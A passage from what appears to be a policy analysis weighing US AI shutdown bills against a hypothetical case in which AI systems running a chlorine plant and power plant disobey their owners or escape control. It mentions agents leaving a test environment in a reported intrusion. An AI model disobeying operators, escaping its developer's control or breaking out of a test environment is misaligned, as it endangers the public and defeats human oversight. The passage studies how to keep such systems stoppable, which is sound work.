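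The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no such right, so the Gulf group would have to challenge the order under general administrative or constitutional law.

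Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer just above the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not treat the higher fine as a business cost.

Perez objects that the secretary could act only after an incident, and that the bill sets no expiry date for orders or conditions for restarting a system. The lack of an expiry date is a serious fault. The need to wait for an incident matters less in version B, because the AI's disobedience at a power plant would be an incident even before anyone was hurt.

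### Why the Gulf group would escape the Act

A company would be covered only if it operates a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, offers that system to outside users, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If the Gulf group used its AI only to run its own plants, it would fail the second condition, despite its $3 billion in revenue.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith says the high revenue threshold should ease concern that the bill will reach "the everyday deployer". That is good news for ordinary businesses that use AI, but it could be a weakness in the Gulf case, where the danger comes from a deployer.

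The secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and might use these updates to add companies that run infrastructure with AI. But a court could object to a rule that dropped a condition Congress had written, and the rule would have to be in force before the emergency. Congress could avoid these problems by extending the definition itself to any company that uses such a system to operate critical infrastructure.

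The proposed law would probably cover the group's outside developer. If the group used a model on the developer's servers, the secretary could order the developer to suspend only the group's account. Unlike the June export-control order against Anthropic, this would let hospitals and other customers keep using the model.

Version A would not count as an incident if the AI systems followed the owner's instructions, but version B clearly would. Version C is harder to classify because no human operator has goals for the AI systems to depart from. The secretary might rely on the developer's intentions instead, especially if the developer's terms of service forbade running critical infrastructure without human supervision. In any version, an order to the developer would probably fail if the group ran a modified copy of the model on its own machines.

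The Act might not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. The Act's emergency provisions generally exclude structured testing, as Anadolu points out, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models had not been released, while the Act covers systems offered to outsiders. The government could reply that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress should settle the question in the Act's text.

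The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on the most advanced models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain.

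### Bills to audit developers or block their models

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, covers transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Officials could learn from these that a developer's model tended to ignore instructions, but knowing this would not stop a customer already using the model.

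The original bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in those three areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised summary, under which the bill would keep state laws that are more protective. A week later there was still no revised bill text. This change could affect the Gulf case, because California requires developers to report some imminent dangers within 24 hours, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

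Also on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline for another bill. The outline has no legal force, and whether the bill would help in the Gulf case will depend on how it defines the companies it covers.

Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care might help people injured by a chlorine release sue the developer. A power to block new model releases would not affect a model the group was already using.

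Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

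A chlorine leak caused by an AI system that had escaped its owner's control but not its developer's might not qualify. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. That would protect developers from improvised orders like the one in June, but the Gulf group might cite it against an EPA order requiring the chlorine plant to run without its AI. Congress should make clear that safety regulators keep their existing powers over plants.

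### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more drastic law in September 2026. It would ban "superintelligence", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

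The bill would cover some systems that are not superintelligent but show warning signs, such as an ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would also forbid anyone to deploy or acquire a banned system. The bill might therefore apply directly to the Gulf group, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act. The new department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. In version C, the department would still need to find someone who could carry out the order.

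Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets linked to the violation, and some decision-makers could face up to 20 years in prison. A company that lost its authorisation might still exist and own its plants. Forfeiture could transfer the data centre to the government without giving it the passwords.

Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, remain in committee. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports Lieu's bill, did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

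### California's earlier attempt

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The bill would have done little about a copy that the Gulf group had modified, because the developer would not control it. It would also have placed a shutdown duty on some operators of large computing clusters, but that duty concerned their customers' use of the machines, so it probably would not have applied to a data centre whose owner was its only user.

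### Perez's reforms

Perez lists six places where officials could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips and the power supply. He argues that lawmakers should provide for all six instead of looking for a single off switch. Whoever controls each one would have to maintain a way to stop the system there, under a plan agreed before the system was used. An agency could order them to act if serious harm was imminent. Its orders would set conditions for restarting and would expire unless the agency renewed them.

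Unlike Lieu's bill, this would cover the Gulf data centre even if its AI had no outside users. But the AI-run company that owned the data centre would have to maintain the equipment, so inspectors would need to test it regularly. Perez would give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to evidence, but he leaves open who should supervise the evaluators.

Some of his other reforms assume that a stop will fail:

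- Physical equipment under an agent's control would need a manual stop that anyone present could use.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.
- Some actions would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel them.
- Institutions would keep copies of essential records where the agent could not change them.

A delay could be especially useful at the Gulf plants, because a court-appointed receiver would have time to intervene if an AI system had to wait 72 hours before cancelling an operator's account. The minimum-service rule would address the region's dependence on the power plant, though practising manual operation would cost money. A manual stop at the chlorine plant would have to start a sequenced shutdown.

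### Misuse, false assurance and cost

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls the switch "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also thinks that letting officials switch off a communications technology would threaten free speech. Congress considered an internet kill switch in 2010 but abandoned the idea, partly because of similar fears.

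The sponsors reply that the government already shuts down AI systems, and that in June it had to do so "awkwardly" with an export law. They want clear authority and a clear process. Their answer is good but incomplete. The bill would require a defined incident, a report to Congress and court review, but it would leave the export-control power in place, so a future administration could still choose that less restricted route. The free-speech concern is weaker for software that controls chlorine valves than for a chatbot with millions of users.

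Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum requirements and stop there. The risk is real because the bill provides for audits after an emergency order but does not require regular drills, so a developer's untested shutdown procedure might fail in use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. A tested minimum would improve on that, so the better response to Thierer's objection is to require drills.

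His last objection is that American developers would bear costs that Chinese ones would not. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know it can be stopped. There is little evidence for either claim. Because the bill's thresholds are high, only a few large companies would bear the direct cost, but extending the bill to infrastructure owners, as the Gulf case requires, would spread the cost more widely.

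Other critics think voluntary rules are the greater danger. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

Hackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. Perez warns that criminals could impersonate an official and issue a false order. Such an order to the Gulf power plant could black out the region, so the operators would need a way to verify orders without relying on the AI systems.

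### Which steps the proposals would cover

The table includes the Ohio and Delaware bills because they deal with who may run a company. A dash means no such power is known.

| Proposal and status in December 2026 | Identifying who is responsible | Orders to AI or its infrastructure | Taking over the plants | Acting across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: House committee | — | Orders to large developers, but not to the Gulf group or its utility | — | Investigations abroad where the law allows |
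| FRONTIER Act: introduced; revised text awaited | Audits and reports on developers | — | — | — |
| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer proposal: outline | — | Depends on the bill text | — | — |
| Senate proposal: draft | — | Could block unsafe models | — | — |
| Anthropic's proposal: private draft | Registered evaluators review developers | A judge could halt a model | — | — |
| Sanders–Casar bill: committees in both houses | Developers and distributors need authorisation | Could disconnect or disable a dangerous system | Forfeiture of some assets, but no new operator | Would seek international agreements |
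| California's SB 1047: vetoed in 2024 | — | Shutdown duties for developers and some computing clusters | — | — |
| Ohio's House Bill 469: introduced in 2025 | Would bar AI systems from management posts | — | — | — |
| Delaware's draft: due in January 2027 | Would recognise companies managed by AI agents | — | — | — |
| Perez's reforms: academic proposal | Each party with a means of stopping the AI has a duty to maintain it | Covers all six places, including servers and power | — | — |
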